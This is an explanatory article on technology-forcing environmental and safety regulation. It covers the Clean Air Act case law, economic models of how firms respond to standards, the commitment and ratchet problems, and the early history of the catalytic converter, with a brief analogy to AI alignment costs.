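# Technology-forcing regulation and induced innovation in safety and environmental standards

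## What technology-forcing regulation is

In technology-forcing regulation, a government sets a binding standard that industry cannot meet with existing technology, or cannot meet at an acceptable cost, and expects industry to develop the technology needed to comply. The best-known example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which led the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to require a 90% cut in hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by 1975, to a limit of 0.41 grams per mile (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, 2007, *Innovation and Technology Policy*).

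The question about such standards is whether a rule can lead firms to develop cheap technology that makes compliance easy. If it can, regulators can set a standard before an affordable way to meet it exists, and the current cost of compliance is a poor guide to the future cost. Otherwise, firms pay heavily to comply, stop selling the product, or persuade the regulator to relax or withdraw the rule.

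Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, write that regulators use it to make firms bear external costs, the harms a product causes to people who neither make nor buy it. Drivers gain almost nothing from their own car's cleaner exhaust, so few would pay extra for it, and manufacturers have little commercial reason to develop the technology.

### Where the term comes from

The phrase "technology-forcing" entered American case law in the mid-1970s. The U.S. Supreme Court applied it to the Clean Air Act in *Train v. NRDC* (1975) and worked out its consequences a year later in *Union Electric v. EPA*.

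Union Electric ran three coal-fired power plants around St. Louis. Missouri's plan, which the EPA approved in 1972, limited sulphur dioxide emissions there, and the company had obtained one-year variances (temporary exemptions) instead of challenging the plan. When the EPA notified it in 1974 that its plants were in violation, Union Electric went to court and argued that economic and technical difficulties had made compliance impossible. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this argument could not overturn the plan. Congress had told the EPA to approve any state plan that met eight listed criteria, and feasibility was not among them. Senator Edmund Muskie, who managed the Senate bill, had warned in 1970 that industries might have to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time". A footnote in the opinion adds that, strictly speaking, no plan is infeasible, because a plant that cannot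 comply can always close. Kramer, in *The 1977 Clean Air Act Amendments*, describes this as an all-or-nothing strategy and records strong opposition from those who objected that it left out economic, technical and social consequences.

The law was less strict in practice than the doctrine suggests. A state could write special treatment for a struggling industry into its plan or grant a variance later. A governor could ask the EPA for a two-year extension of the deadline, or for a one-year postponement where a plant was essential to national security or to public health or welfare. When the EPA found a violation, it could issue an order allowing a "reasonable" time to comply. The U.S. Supreme Court said that firms should raise claims of infeasibility through these channels. It also acknowledged that technology forcing carried risks, which Congress had chosen to accept. The case therefore established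 that Congress may require what firms cannot yet do, though whether firms then find a way is a separate factual question.

### Other ways to reach the same limit

Suppose a government wants new cars to emit no more than 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile, but the cleanest car that anyone has shown to be practical emits 2 grams (an invented figure). A technology-forcing standard makes 0.41 grams the legal limit from a set date.

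A best-available-technology standard would instead require every manufacturer to match the 2-gram car. This makes the other manufacturers improve, but it gives the leader no reason to go further. Part of the reason, Hart (2018) explains in *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?*, is that when every firm faces the same cost for the same known equipment, the industry can add that cost to its prices. He cites American rules of the 1990s on chlorine in paper-making as an example. A firm that demonstrates something better may also bring a stricter rule on itself, which gives it a reason to hold improvements back. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

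These two kinds of standard are harder to separate than the example suggests. Resources' *Environmental Rule Making in Action* points out that "best" and "feasible" are both ambiguous, since experts disagree about whether a new technology is commercially proven, and equipment that suits a large modern plant may not suit an old, small one. The rules that led American power plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from flue gas, are hard to classify. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, first class them as best-available-technology rules and later as technology-forcing rules aimed at a particular solution. Both labels are defensible, because scrubbers existed when the rules came in but few people would have called them a mature product.

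A pollution tax sets a price on each gram emitted but leaves the quantity open. Write *C(e)* for the cost of building a car that emits *e* grams per mile, and *t* for the tax that the manufacturer expects to pay, over the car's life, for each gram per mile. The manufacturer chooses *e* to minimize *C(e) + te*, and so cuts emissions until removing one more gram per mile would cost *t*. Schmalensee and Stavins (2019) explain in *Policy Evolution under the Clean Air Act* that when every source faces the same tax, the cuts happen wherever they are cheapest, and the government doesn't need to know anyone's costs. A tax also rewards a manufacturer for reaching 0.2 grams per mile, while a fixed limit of 0.41 offers no reward for going below it. But if no cheap device appears, the manufacturer pays the tax and the air stays dirty, whereas a fixed limit restricts emissions in law but leaves the cost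 of meeting it uncertain.

Such taxes have never been used under the Clean Air Act. Schmalensee and Stavins blame the difficulty of choosing the right rate and, more important politically, that a taxed firm pays twice, once to reduce its emissions and again for whatever it still emits. The legal scholar David Driesen argues that economists exaggerate the contrast between standards and economic incentives (summarised in Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, 2005). In his view, an ordinary standard is also an economic incentive, because the threat of a penalty makes firms look for the cheapest adequate technology.

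With a subsidy, the government pays part of the cost of research or part of the price of a cleaner car. Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, in *Technology Policy for Energy and the Environment*, distinguish the market failure that produces too much pollution from the one that produces too little new technology, which occurs because much of the benefit of a firm's invention goes to its competitors and customers. The case for a subsidy rests on the second failure, so a government may want a research subsidy to encourage invention as well as a tax or standard to reduce pollution. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, adds government purchasing as another way to steer technology.

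A prize pays a fixed sum to whoever first builds a car that emits less than 0.41 grams. If nobody succeeds, the government pays nothing and the car industry carries on as before. Even if a winner shows that such a car can be built, no manufacturer has to fit the device to the cars it sells. Because buyers get so little from cleaner exhaust, a prize would probably also need a rule requiring manufacturers to sell cleaner cars.

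### Performance and design standards

The limit of 0.41 grams per mile is a performance standard because it sets the result and lets the firm choose the method. A design standard requires a particular device or method, such as a catalytic converter (a unit in the exhaust pipe that turns pollutants into less harmful gases). Keohane, Revesz and Stavins (1997) use these terms, though other writers call a design standard a technology standard. A performance standard also needs a test. Johnson, following the historian Lee Vinsel, describes the American emission rules as a criterion combined with a testing protocol, so that a firm could try any design and still know whether it had passed.

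Either kind of standard can be technology-forcing. As Lee and colleagues explain, a regulator can demand a result beyond the reach of current technology, or it can demand a specific technology that nobody has finished developing but experts expect to work. The second approach can save consumers the cost of having every firm explore every option. But its success depends on the experts having picked the right device, and once firms have fitted that device, they have little reason to look for a better one.

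Performance standards have less of an advantage in practice than on paper, because regulators often derive the required performance from a prototype, a point Lee and colleagues take from the policy scholar Robert Leone. An agency that wants to demand 0.41 grams needs reason to think the figure is attainable, and it usually relies on a device that has come close on a test bench. The figure then reflects what that device can do, and the deadline reflects how long it will take to get that device ready. A manufacturer with a different idea, perhaps a new kind of engine that might reach 0.2 grams in ten years, still has to reach 0.41 in five. Because of that deadline, most firms will go with the prototype, even though the text of the rule allows any method.

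The American crash protection rule of 1970 followed the same pattern more openly. It limited injuries to a dummy in a frontal collision at up to 30 miles per hour, a limit that any system might in principle meet. But the Secretary of Transportation, John Volpe, had already made clear publicly that he wanted airbags.

Political pressure can also narrow the ways of meeting a standard. In 1977 Congress required new coal-fired plants to remove some of the sulphur from their flue gas, whatever coal they burned, which in effect made scrubbers compulsory. Schmalensee and Stavins call this a victory for producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, because power companies could otherwise have met the emission limits by switching to low-sulphur coal from the West.

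### Four things a rule may bring about

Induced innovation is innovation whose rate or direction changes because prices or rules have changed. Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2002), in *Environmental Policy and Technological Change*, explain the idea by noting that firms do research to make money, so a rule that makes pollution expensive makes research into avoiding it more profitable. "Innovation" covers several activities, and a rule may affect one without affecting the others.

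The economist Joseph Schumpeter separated invention, the first working out of a new idea, from innovation, the step of bringing it to market, and both from diffusion, its spread among users. Taylor and colleagues add learning by doing, the improvement that comes with experience of running the equipment. Putting the two lists together gives four possible effects of a rule:

- **Invention.** Somebody has a technical idea that nobody had before.
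- **Development.** A firm turns a known idea into a product that works reliably and that it can sell. As Jaffe and colleagues note, a firm can do this without ever inventing anything.
- **Adoption.** Firms or customers install a product that is already on the market.
- **Cost reduction through production.** Makers and operators find cheaper ways to build and run the product as they gain experience with it.

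The scrubber shows why the difference matters. Power stations in London were removing sulphur dioxide from their flue gas as early as 1926, so the basic idea predates the American rules of the 1970s. A market for scrubbers developed after those rules. Taylor and colleagues count one scrubber vendor in the United States at the start of the decade and sixteen by its end. They find that wider use of the equipment contributed to later improvements in its cost and performance, and that regulation also stimulated new inventions that built on the old technique.

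The most direct effect of a binding rule is adoption. A new technology spreads slowly when left to the market. One standard model treats this spread like an infection, with *df/dt = βf(1 − f)*, where *f* is the share of potential users who have adopted the technology and *β* measures how readily users pick it up from one another. Growth is slow while few people have the technology, fast in the middle, and slow again when few potential users remain. An enforced limit on all new cars bypasses this gradual spread for new cars, but it does not affect cars already on the road. Schmalensee and Stavins note that rules confined to new equipment encourage firms to keep old equipment longer.

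Each effect also needs its own evidence, because a jump in patents after a new standard does not by itself mean that costs fell. Patents mainly record invention, although inventors usually file them hoping for a sale. Sales figures show adoption. To see whether production has made a technology cheaper, researchers plot its cost against the amount industry has built or used.

### Compliance cost and its counterpart in AI

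Compliance cost is what a firm spends or gives up to meet a rule. It includes lost product quality, which equipment budgets don't show, as when a car passes the emission test but stalls in cold weather. The Porter hypothesis holds that well-designed regulation induces innovation. Its strong version holds that this innovation more than offsets the compliance cost.

Three terms from artificial intelligence correspond to parts of this vocabulary. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. A safeguard is a measure in or around the system that prevents a specified harm, such as a filter that blocks help with building weapons. The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost capability of a safe AI system compared with an unsafe one. It is closer to compliance cost than to a tax paid to the government, though a developer may bear it even when no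 rule is in force.

Adding a filter is like bolting a device to an exhaust pipe, while alignment is more like redesigning the engine. A rule could well get every developer to adopt a known filter without lowering the cost of alignment.

### What would count as evidence

If the cost of meeting the 0.41-gram limit fell by half in the ten years after its adoption, technology forcing could explain the drop, but electronics and materials might also have become cheaper for other reasons. Isolating the rule's effect requires a comparison with what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Johnson identifies this as a central difficulty in linking regulation to new technology, though she judges that carmakers were unlikely to have tackled emissions unprompted.

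To estimate what would have happened without a rule, researchers use the trend before it, similar technologies that no rule covered, or firms in countries without the rule. All of these comparisons have weaknesses. Taylor and colleagues find that anticipation of regulation alone stimulates invention, so the trend before a rule may already reflect its influence. Foreign car makers that sell in the United States must also meet American limits, so they are a poor control group.

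Cases also need to be chosen carefully. Lee and colleagues write that technology-forcing rules are generally acknowledged to drive innovation, citing substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, scrubbers and car exhaust controls. These are all successes, which tend to be studied more often. Gerard and Lave compare the catalytic converter with the airbag, which the US government tried to require from the same manufacturers at about the same time, but which did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years. Hart gives California's 1990 zero-emission vehicle rule as an example of overreach, since the state had to scale it back. A fair count has to include rules like these, as well as any that regulators dropped so early that nobody studied them.

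Even the celebrated cases are hard to judge. Congress put off the 90% cut in hydrocarbons from 1975 to 1980 and relaxed the final limit on nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. Cars were still cleaner in the 1980s, so whether the rule counts as a success or a partial failure depends on whether it is judged by that improvement or by its original limits and deadlines. Delays also affect how firms behave, because a manufacturer that expects the government to give way has less reason to prepare. The regulator's difficulty in convincing firms that it will not give way is known as the commitment problem.

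## Economic models of how firms respond

A carmaker preparing for a standard has to spend money now on research that may fail, to meet a rule that the government may later relax. Economists have modelled what determines the direction of research, when investing is profitable for a single firm, and how a firm's choice depends on its rivals and the regulator.

### Prices, markets and past research

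The economist John Hicks proposed in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when the relative prices of labour, capital and other inputs change, inventors look for ways to save on whatever has become more expensive. If wages rise faster than the price of machinery, for instance, they try to build machines that need fewer workers. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of air-conditioners, which innovation made cheaper to buy while energy prices were stable and more energy-efficient after oil prices rose. A limit on pollution has a similar effect on innovation.

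Prices are only part of an inventor's calculation, because the number of likely buyers and the state of existing technology matter too. The theory of directed technical change, which Daron Acemoglu set out from 1998 onwards, brings these together. In the 2012 model, the economy produces its output from a clean input and a dirty one, such as renewable and fossil energy. Each scientist chooses whether to work on clean or dirty machines, and one who succeeds earns the profit on the improved machine for one period. The expected profit from clean research, relative to dirty research, is

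*Πc/Πd = (ηc/ηd) × (pc/pd)^(1/(1−α)) × (Lc/Ld) × (Ac/Ad)*

Here *η* is the chance of success, *p* the price of the input, *L* the number of workers who use the machines (and so the size of the market for them), *A* the productivity the machines had already reached, and *α* the weight of machines in production. The last ratio matters because each improvement builds on earlier ones, and a 10% improvement to a good machine is worth more than the same improvement to a poor one.

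High prices draw research towards the less advanced input, while a large market and more productive existing machines draw it towards the more advanced one. If the two inputs are close enough substitutes, research goes to the more advanced one. Suppose that *α* is one third, that the elasticity of substitution is 3 (a 1% rise in one input's relative price cuts its relative use by 3%), and that clean machines are half as productive as dirty ones. Clean research is then only about 40% as profitable as dirty research, so every scientist works on dirty machines and the gap widens. To reverse this, the government would have to add roughly 150% to the profits from clean research. If it waited until clean machines were only a quarter as productive, it would have to add more than 500%.

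Acemoglu and colleagues instead measure the cost of delay by how long growth stays slow after the government intervenes, a period that is also longer when the gap is wider. They find that the policy can be temporary, because once clean machines are far enough ahead, scientists choose to work on them without a subsidy. A temporary policy can avert environmental disaster only if the elasticity is at least 1/(1 − *α*), or 1.5 in the example, and the environment starts in good enough condition. With weaker substitutes, the government has to intervene permanently, and if the inputs are complements, averting disaster requires an end to economic growth.

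The model deals with taxes and subsidies, but a standard can be included as a change in market size, because a limit on every new car makes each one a potential sale for a compliant device. The result about temporary policy is harder to apply to standards. An electric car might eventually outsell petrol cars without policy support, but a device that only cleans exhaust will always cost more than no device, so manufacturers would have little reason to keep fitting it if the limit lapsed.

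### One firm's decision

Suppose a carmaker can already meet a new limit at a cost of *c0* per car, and that research costing *F* might bring this down to *c1*. It expects to sell *Q* cars. The research has a chance *p* of succeeding, and there is a chance *q* that the government will enforce the limit. Without research, the firm's expected cost is *qQc0*. With research, it is *F + qQ[pc1 + (1 − p)c0]*. Research therefore pays if

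*p × q × Q × (c0 − c1) > F*

For example, a firm that sells a million cars might save $300 on each, or $300 million in total, if its research succeeds and the government enforces the rule. If the research costs $100 million and has an even chance of success, the expected saving is $150 million multiplied by *q*, the firm's estimate of the chance of enforcement. The firm invests only if *q* is above two thirds. At 60%, it would do better to wait, even though it thinks the government will probably enforce the rule.

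A firm that sells 200,000 cars would not invest even if enforcement were certain, since its expected saving would be only $30 million. Five such firms together have the same stake as the large firm. They could share the research, or an outside supplier could do the research and sell to all of them.

If a firm may pay a fine instead of complying, it will never spend more than the fine to meet the limit, so *c0* in the condition cannot exceed the fine. A small fine therefore reduces the return on research, even if the government is certain to collect it.

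The calculation changes if no existing method would meet the limit at any price, because a firm whose research fails then loses its sales. If the firm makes $2,000 on each car before compliance costs, and the new device would cost $200, success is worth $1,800 a car instead of $300. With the other figures unchanged, the firm should invest if it puts the chance of enforcement above one in nine.

This argument for setting impossible standards is weaker than it looks, because *q* is unlikely to stay the same. Closing down a large manufacturer hurts its workers, suppliers and customers, so a government is less likely to enforce a rule when that would be the result. The threat of lost sales therefore increases what the firm could lose but makes the loss less likely. The threat works best when someone else has met the standard, because the government can then enforce the rule against one firm without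 stopping the whole industry.

### Two carmakers and a supplier

In a simple game with invented figures, two carmakers face a limit that neither can meet. Either can develop a suitable device for 100, and development always succeeds. Fitting the device to its cars costs a firm another 80. If only one firm develops the device, the other can buy the right to use it for 150. If neither does, the government postpones the rule and nobody pays anything.

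If only A develops the device, A spends 180 and receives 150 from B for the right to use it, so A ends at −30. B also spends 80 on fitting the device and ends at −230. If both develop the device, neither has anything to sell the other, and each ends at −180.

| | B develops | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A develops** | A −180, B −180 | A −30, B −230 |
| **A waits** | A −230, B −30 | A 0, B 0 |

If A expects B to wait, A does better by waiting too, since 0 is better than −30. If A expects B to develop the device, A does better by developing it too, since −180 is better than −230. The same is true for B, so there are two equilibria, one where both firms wait and one where both develop the device. In either one, neither firm can gain by changing its choice alone. The same rule, with the same costs, can therefore lead to either a new technology or a postponement.

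Both carmakers prefer that neither develops the device, but developing it becomes A's better choice once A thinks the chance that B is developing it is above three in eight. An agreement to develop nothing, or to do all such research jointly, would remove each firm's fear that its rival is developing the device alone.

A modest penalty would also be enough. If the government charged each firm 31 for the postponement, a firm that expected its rival to wait would rather develop the device and end at −30. The penalty can be far smaller than the 180 that compliance costs because a lone innovator recovers most of its spending from its rival. But if the rival could copy the device for free, the innovator would end at −180 and the copier at −80. Each firm would then do better to wait whatever the other did, and the only equilibrium would be for neither to develop it.

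An outside supplier, such as a chemical company, may also be able to develop the device for 100. If both carmakers wait, the supplier can sell to each for 150 and make a profit of 200, so mutual inaction is no longer an equilibrium. Carmakers that expect the supplier to enter may prefer to spend 100 on their own device, which would force the supplier to charge just under 100. Two sales at that price would still bring in almost twice what the supplier spent.

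The supplier's market exists only if the government enforces the rule, so it has no reason to hope for a postponement. This dependence also makes it vulnerable, because at a price of 100 each it needs the chance of enforcement to be above one half, and the carmakers may tell the regulator that the supplier's device doesn't work well enough in real cars.

### The commitment problem

In the game, the government automatically postpones the rule if nobody is ready. Real governments say they will enforce their rules, but firms have reason to doubt it. Suppose a carmaker has done no research by the deadline. It is too late to change how much the firm spent on research, so the government weighs the benefit of cleaner air against the cost of making an unprepared firm comply, and it may well prefer to give way. A firm that foresees this won't prepare. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent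 because the government wants to make the threat in advance but not to carry it out when the deadline arrives.

Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, gives American fuel-economy standards as an example. Congress set them in 1975 for model years from 1978. In 1984 and 1985, carmakers asked for relief for the following model years, and the government granted it only when those years began. By then it was too late to improve the cars, so without relief manufacturers would have had to change the mix of models they sold, at a higher cost.

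Taken strictly, this reasoning predicts that firms will never prepare and governments will never enforce. Kleit points out that this is apparently untrue, since carmakers installed pollution controls in the 1970s after complaints and some delay. His explanation is that the government has several parts with different interests. The agency that runs the programme prefers to enforce the standard because it answers to the congressional committee that wrote the standard. The president considers the interests of the whole country and may want to grant relief, but may be too weak or too busy to overrule the agency, so firms don't know which of the two will prevail.

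In Kleit's model, a firm can improve its product early, by an amount *F* at a cost of *aF²*, or at the last minute, by an amount *H* at a cost of *bH²*, where *b* is generally larger than *a*. A president who is able to intervene will set the standard at whatever the firm has already achieved plus a fixed last-minute improvement. Early work then saves the firm nothing, because it will have to make the same last-minute improvement in any case. If the president cannot intervene, the original standard stands and early work spares the firm expensive late work. With a chance *r* of relief, the firm does a fraction

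*k = (1 − r)(a + b) / (a + b(1 − r))*

of the early work that would be best for society. If last-minute work costs three times as much (*b* = 3*a*), a firm that sees an even chance of relief still does 80% of it. At a 90% chance of relief, it does about 31%. Imperfect credibility can therefore go a long way if late compliance is expensive enough. The firm in the earlier investment example needed better odds because its research was a single project that it either undertook or didn't.

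Reputation adds to the effect when the standard covers more than one period. A president who grants relief once shows the firm that he can, and the firm then does no early work for the next period. He may therefore refuse relief to a firm that has come fairly close to the standard, even if granting it would be better in the short run. He is less likely to refuse before an election, when he cares more about winning votes than about the following year's standard.

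Firms may also know more than the regulator about what they can achieve. Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, modelled an industry that chooses its research spending jointly and faces a regulator who cannot commit to a standard. According to the summary in Puller (2006), *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, the industry has an incentive to spend too little if the regulator is unsure of the industry's potential. Such a regulator cannot easily tell whether slow progress is due to a hard problem or a lack of effort, so the industry can pass off a lack of effort as a hard problem.

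Gersbach and Glazer (1999), in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, call this behaviour a hold-up, in which firms do not invest and so force the regulator to abandon a rule. They show that a tax on emissions may not solve the problem, presumably because a government can also cut a tax once it sees that nobody has invested. Tradable permits can solve it. The government limits total emissions, and firms buy and sell the right to emit. A firm that has invested may have permits to spare, and one that has not must buy them, so not investing is risky if other firms invest. Gersbach and Glazer find an equilibrium in which every firm invests and the government imposes the regulation, even if no permits are traded.

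Breitscheidel and Gersbach (2005), in *Self-Financing Environmental Mechanisms*, explore another remedy, a combination of taxes and subsidies that pays for itself. A similar scheme could work in the two-carmaker game. Suppose the government promises that if only one firm develops the device, the other must pay it an extra 31. A lone innovator then ends up with 1 instead of −30, so mutual inaction is no longer an equilibrium. Both firms develop the device, and the government never has to collect the payment.

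### The ratchet effect

A regulator who cannot commit to a standard may also tighten it when firms do well. Under this ratchet effect, a firm that finds a cheaper way to comply loses part of its savings to the cost of meeting a stricter rule.

Puller set out to measure how much damage this does and whether competition reduces it. In his model, a regulator announces a standard, firms spend on research that makes compliance cheaper, the regulator sees the results and revises the standard, and the firms then compete for customers. For comparison, he also solves a version in which the regulator cannot revise anything. With one set of illustrative figures, he gets these results:

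| | Cut in external cost per unit | Level of innovation | Share of possible welfare gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, fixed standard | 90% | 0.12 | 98% |
| One firm, revisable standard | 77% | 0 | 83% |
| Two firms, fixed standard | 98% | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two firms, revisable standard | 97% | 0.08 | 99% |

In models where the regulator can tighten a standard after firms innovate, a monopolist does no research, but two competing firms do almost as much as they would under a fixed standard. If one firm holds back, the other can innovate, show the regulator that a stricter standard is affordable, and gain because complying costs its rival more. Economists call this strategy "raising rivals' costs."

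Puller gives examples of firms that seem to have done this. The appliance maker Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency rules. In June 1991, the oil company Unocal showed California's air regulator that refiners could make cleaner petrol fairly cheaply. That November, the regulator adopted standards that overlapped with a patent Unocal had applied for but not disclosed. Courts later allowed Unocal to collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent. A regulator that relies on a leading firm for evidence of what is feasible may therefore adopt a rule that favours that firm's product.

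Competition helps much less when firms can copy each other. In Puller's two-firm model, innovation falls from 0.08 to 0.04 if 40% of each firm's technology spills over to its rival, and to zero if 80% does. If compliance costs one firm somewhat more than the other, the regulator may relax the standard to keep that firm in business, which leaves the other little reason to innovate. If the difference is large, the more efficient firm may innovate heavily to drive its rival out. For some moderate differences, a revisable standard produces more innovation than a fixed one.

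Puller warns that these results depend on the figures and equations he chose. His figures also describe a fairly easy case for the regulator, who would find it worthwhile to cut the external cost by 77% even with no innovation. The monopolist can therefore weaken the standard but can't eliminate it. If existing technology were so poor that the regulator would drop the standard altogether, holding back innovation would benefit the firm more and probably harm society more.

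### Standards compared with taxes and permits

Lee and colleagues note that earlier writers generally thought taxes and permits gave firms more incentive to improve their technology than standards did. An influential ranking by Milliman and Prince (1989) put auctioned permits first, emission taxes and subsidies for cutting emissions second, and free permits and standards last. Requate (2005), in *Dynamic incentives by environmental policy instruments*, surveys this work and explains why the ranking depends on how one measures incentives.

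In an invented example, each firm in a large industry would emit 10 tons without regulation. With old equipment, cutting *x* tons costs a total of $5*x*², so the first ton costs $5, the second $15 and the third $25. New equipment halves these costs. The government wants each firm to cut 4 tons. It can order this directly, charge a tax of $40 a ton, or issue permits for 6 tons per firm, which would at first trade at $40 a ton.

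Under the standard, the old equipment costs $80 to run and the new equipment $40, so switching saves $40. Under the tax, a firm with the new equipment cuts 8 tons and pays tax on only 2, so its total bill falls from $320 to $240, a saving of $80. With auctioned permits, if the whole industry switches, demand for permits falls and their price drops to $20. Each firm's bill then falls from $320 to $160, a saving of $160. Switching therefore saves the most under auctioned permits, less under the tax and least under the standard, the same order Milliman and Prince found.

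But a single small firm benefits from the lower permit price whether or not it has switched. If every other firm already has the new equipment, the last firm saves only $20 by buying it.

| | Saving per firm if all switch | Gain to the last firm that switches |
|---|---|---|
| Auctioned permits | $160 | $20 |
| Tax of $40 a ton | $80 | $80 |
| Free permits | $40 | $20 |
| Standard | $40 | $40 |

If the new equipment costs $30 to install, every firm buys it under the tax or the standard, but only about 63% do under either kind of permit. At $60, every firm buys it under the tax, about 15% under permits and none under the standard. Requate and Wolfram Unold re-examined the earlier comparison along these lines in a 2003 article. In *On the Incentives Created by Policy Instruments to Adopt Advanced Abatement Technology* (2001), they had found that if the government fixes its target before the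 technology appears, taxes lead firms to invest too much and permits too little. Auctioned and free permits give firms the same incentive to invest.

The ranking also depends on what the government knows. Requate concludes that taxes and permits are almost equivalent if the government can foresee the new technology or adjust optimally to it, which is a demanding condition. Marin (1991), in *Firm incentives to promote technological change in pollution control*, objects that governments choose emission targets fairly arbitrarily because they don't know what it costs firms to cut emissions. Including standards in the ranking requires a further assumption. Jung, Krutilla and Boyd (1996), in *Incentives for Advanced Pollution Abatement Technology at the Industry Level*, could do so only by assuming that the regulator had already given each firm its own limit, set so that emission cuts were divided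 efficiently among firms, which a single limit for all of them would not achieve.

For technology forcing, the main weakness of these rankings is that they compare policies designed for the old equipment. Suppose the standard in the example required a cut of 8 tons instead of 4. The old equipment would then cost $320 to run and the new equipment $160, so switching would save $160, twice as much as under the $40 tax. Switching would save even more, $230, under a tax of $80 a ton, which would make firms with the old equipment cut 8 tons. A strict standard therefore gives firms a stronger incentive to switch than a mild tax does, although a tax gives a stronger incentive than a standard of similar strictness. If legislators will pass a demanding standard but not an equally demanding tax, the standard may induce more innovation in practice.

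Most of this literature also concerns the adoption of equipment that already exists. Requate finds that the timing of the government's commitment is not crucial for adoption in competitive markets. But commitment encourages research when the firms that develop the technology have market power, as the outside supplier does in the two-carmaker game. Such a supplier has to pay for research before the regulator has any technology to assess.

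### The supply of researchers

All these calculations treat the cost of research as fixed. A rule that covers a whole industry may raise it, because every firm starts looking for the same specialists at once. The economist Austan Goolsbee studied this problem for government research spending in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). He found that much of the extra money went into higher pay, since the number of scientists and engineers changes little in the short run. He estimated that studies that ignore this may overstate the effect of research policy by 30 to 50%.

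Goolsbee's evidence concerns public spending, but a rule that increases private demand for researchers should have a similar effect. In the earlier example, the carmaker invested $100 million if it thought the chance of enforcement was above 67%. If competition for engineers raised the cost to $130 million, the chance would have to be above 87%. Some firms that would invest if they were the only ones hiring may therefore hold back when the whole industry is hiring.

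Compliance work takes researchers away from other projects. Acemoglu and colleagues model this by fixing the number of scientists, so every scientist who moves to clean technology leaves dirty technology. Output then grows more slowly until clean machines are as productive as dirty ones. A carmaker might similarly lose a better engine or safer brakes that its engineers had no time to develop, and its accounts will not show this loss as a cost of the rule.

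A longer deadline eases the shortage of engineers by giving existing ones time to retrain and universities time to train more, though it also gives firms longer to lobby for relief. The shortage is worse where firms duplicate each other's work. If two carmakers each develop the same device, they need two research teams, while a supplier that sells to both needs one.

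## Exhaust standards and the catalytic converter, 1960–1981

California's first law on exhaust controls avoided the commitment problem because the state waited for the technology. A 1960 act set up a board to test control devices, which would become compulsory on new cars once the board had certified two. Dexter (1979), in *Case Study of the Innovation Process*, a history of the catalytic converter written for the US Department of Transportation, dates the exhaust requirement to 1963, when the legislature authorised the state to impose controls within a year after certifying that practical systems were available at a reasonable cost.

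Carmakers could delay such a requirement by not producing a device, but they couldn't stop other firms from producing one. In March 1964, they told the state that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. In June, the state certified four devices. Three were catalytic converters, each from a team of independent firms, such as the chemical company American Cyanamid and its partner Walker Manufacturing. In August, the carmakers announced that they could fit their own systems to their 1966 models.

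None of those systems used a catalyst. Chrysler altered the carburettor and the ignition timing so that the engine burned a leaner mixture, with more air and less fuel. General Motors (GM), Ford and American Motors made similar changes and added a pump that blew air into the hot exhaust to burn off more of the pollutants. Chrysler's system was cheaper than the independent suppliers' devices, and the other carmakers' systems cost about the same as those devices, so buyers paid no more. But the suppliers sold none of their devices for the 1966 models, even though the devices had met the state's test.

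Since the carmakers' solution consisted largely of engine adjustments, they could probably have offered it earlier. In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued the four companies and their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, alleging that they had agreed since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls, and had also agreed to tell California that exhaust controls were impossible before the 1967 models. The companies did work together, as Dexter records a joint committee on air pollution from 1955. An agreement to hold back would have removed the fear, described in the earlier two-carmaker game, that a rival was developing the device alone. The case was settled in October 1969. The companies admitted nothing but accepted a ban on such agreements, so no court ruled on the allegation.

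### The limits of 1970

In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress set the deadline first, reversing California's sequence. New cars had to emit 90% less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide than 1970 models by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxide than 1971 models by 1976. The limits were 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons, 3.4 for carbon monoxide and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides.

Cars had to stay within the limits for five years or 50,000 miles. *Effect of Emissions Regulation on Vehicle Attributes, Cost, and Price* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004) gives the penalty as up to $10,000 for each car sold in violation. That was more than most new cars cost, so the fine effectively banned their sale.

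The law had some support within the industry. According to Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, supported it in 1970 because he thought buyers would not choose to pay for cleaner cars.

The Act contained a feasibility clause for cars, although the Supreme Court later held that infeasibility was no ground for rejecting a state's plan for its power plants. The U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973) reproduces the clause. The head of the EPA could suspend the 1975 limits for one year only, and only if the suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare. Applicants had to have made "all good faith efforts" to comply and had to show that effective technology was not available in time.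 A National Academy of Sciences study also had to have found nothing to contradict them.

Volvo applied for a suspension in March 1972, and Chrysler, Ford, GM and the truck maker International Harvester followed. At the hearings that spring, the carmakers said the technology to meet the limits was not available for mass production. Ernest Starkman, GM's vice president for environmental affairs, told a Senate hearing the same year that the limits also did not appear to be warranted on health grounds. Chen and colleagues find that the industry generally complained more about unreasonable cost than about impossibility. In a full-page newspaper advertisement in 1973, Chrysler said a compliant car would cost up to $1,300 more to own and drive over five years.

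Catalyst makers contradicted the carmakers who were their customers. Engelhard, a precious-metals company, told the EPA that its converter had stayed within the 1975 limits for 25,000 miles of driving, and later in 1972 it announced a 50,000-mile run. Ford, which was developing the device with Engelhard, replied that the tests had used lead-free petrol and a special oil that drivers would not be able to buy in 1975. It also objected that the longer test had not followed the EPA's driving cycle.

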